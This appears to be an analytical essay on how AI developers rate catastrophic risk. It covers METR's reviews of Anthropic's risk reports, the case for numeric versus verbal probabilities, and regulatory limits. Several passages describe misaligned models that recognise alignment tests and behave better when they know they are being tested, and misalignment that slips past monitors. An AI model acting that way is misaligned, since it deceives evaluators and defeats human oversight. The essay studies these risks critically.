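METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing, and that they changed some wording after its feedback but none of their conclusions.

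This is useful support for the rating, but reviewers who see only the company's own account can't check whether the evidence is complete, only whether the conclusion follows from it. For example, an assessor who relied on Anthropic's records before the company found the gap in its biological weapons classifiers could have made the same mistake as the company.

An earlier review by METR (2026) raised a more specific objection. The review, from March 2026, covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests are. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it seems. The "very unlikely" in the August argument has the same weakness because it depends partly on alignment tests. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the argument's limitations, but according to thezvi,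 it thinks this only partly undermines the tests. thezvi thinks the effect is much stronger for a dangerous model, which has the most reason to behave well when it thinks it is being tested.

This objection can be stated as a conditional probability. Suppose alignment tests detect 90 percent of misaligned models overall but only 30 percent of those that try to hide their misalignment. Most of the models that could cause a catastrophe would try to hide it, so the relevant miss rate is 70 percent, not 10.

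thezvi has a similar objection to the claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If misalignment is pervasive but still unknown, the company's tests and monitors have already failed to find it, so they are less likely than usual to stop the harm. Anthropic does discuss this problem, and its choice of "somewhat likely" instead of "likely" seems to allow for it. Whether the allowance is large enough is impossible to judge without knowing what probability the words stand for.

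thezvi considers the eight pathways a useful list but rejects the conclusion that dealing with them deals with the risk. Anthropic knew the pathways when it designed its defenses, so handling them is little evidence of how it would cope with one it didn't anticipate. The case would be more convincing if outsiders wrote a separate list and Anthropic's existing defenses also worked against it.

The reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic more sharply about the risk from automated research, which is that AI could speed up research and development too much for society to control. The company's February report called this risk very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. Anthropic planned changes in response, and in May METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original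 to cover the changes it expected the company to make to the public report.

By August, Anthropic rated the risk as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says the company had become less sure of this because the most capable models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. The reviewers agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

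SiliconANGLE describes that threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to accelerate it. Anthropic said it had not reached this point, though with less confidence than before. The two organizations could agree that the risk was "low" and still disagree about whether progress had doubled, but that disagreement would be easier to resolve than one about the meaning of "low", because both can try to measure the pace of progress.

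### Whether to use numbers at all

Anthropic prefers words to numbers for misalignment risk mainly because there is no record of past catastrophes from misaligned AI from which to calculate a rate, and no one can count unknown forms of misalignment. A figure such as 0.3 percent might be only one person's impression, yet readers would treat it as a measurement. Touzet and colleagues, who favor numbers, also accept that quantitative estimates are not always feasible or appropriate. thezvi agrees that Anthropic's formula is true by definition but doubts that it is useful for thinking about the risk, since it isn't clear how anyone could measure the terms.

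Long arguments can also be much less certain than the claims they rest on. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and the company is 95 percent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. If the company doesn't know how the claims are related, the chance could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. To be 95 percent sure that ten independent claims are all true, the company needs to be about 99.5 percent sure of each, which is hard to justify for judgments about how AI models will behave.

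Murray and colleagues accept that this partly applies to their own method, but argue that ranges and simulation still allow confident conclusions. This is true only of weak enough conclusions. In the ransom example, an analyst can be about 95 percent confident that the average yearly damage is below $105 million, but not that it is below $10 million.

The better argument for numbers is that they expose assumptions. A prediction that AI will raise yearly damage tenfold is much easier to refute than one that AI will raise it "significantly", because if damage stays the same, the model behind the prediction was clearly wrong somewhere. Murray and colleagues add that numbers let people compare AI with better-understood risks and find out which step they disagree about. For example, two experts who both call a risk "low" may discover that one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000.

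The terms are also hard to estimate in words. Calling misalignment "very unlikely" is a judgment about its probability, and leaving out the number doesn't make that judgment more reliable. Because Anthropic gave numerical ranges for a new biological weapon, which is also an unprecedented event, thezvi could identify the two estimates that seemed too low.

A reasonable compromise is to define each word as a broad numerical band. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others that uses bands spanning orders of magnitude, with stated odds for every level of likelihood. If "very low" meant less than 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" meant between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, readers would know roughly what Anthropic's change in August meant, and the company wouldn't have to claim it could tell 1 in 3,000 from 1 in 4,000.

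### Comparing an estimate with a limit

An estimate in real units can be compared with a limit in the same units. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can calculate whether a design meets that limit, but they couldn't if the limit were just "very low".

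The limit also has to specify which part of the distribution it applies to. In the ransom example, the average yearly damage has a median of $6 million, a mean of $27 million and a 5 percent chance of exceeding $105 million. If a regulator set a limit of $20 million, the AI model would meet it on the median but not on the mean. Srivastava avoids this ambiguity by comparing the upper confidence bound with the limit. Srivastava also requires organizations to set the limit before the test, because a company that has already seen the result can always choose a limit that its product meets.

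Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they examined, including nuclear power and finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits society set in advance. They also explain that the guarantees will be hard to provide because developers don't design the internal workings of an AI model part by part, so they can't show from the design that it will never do a particular thing.

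Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to reduce risk until they judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act doesn't define an acceptable level. It became law in August 2024. The high-risk requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

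The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Touzet and colleagues note that the code explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks, which could cause large-scale harm. Signatories also have to define in advance what makes such a risk acceptable. They can largely choose their own criteria, including a qualitative level such as "moderate" or a probability distribution.
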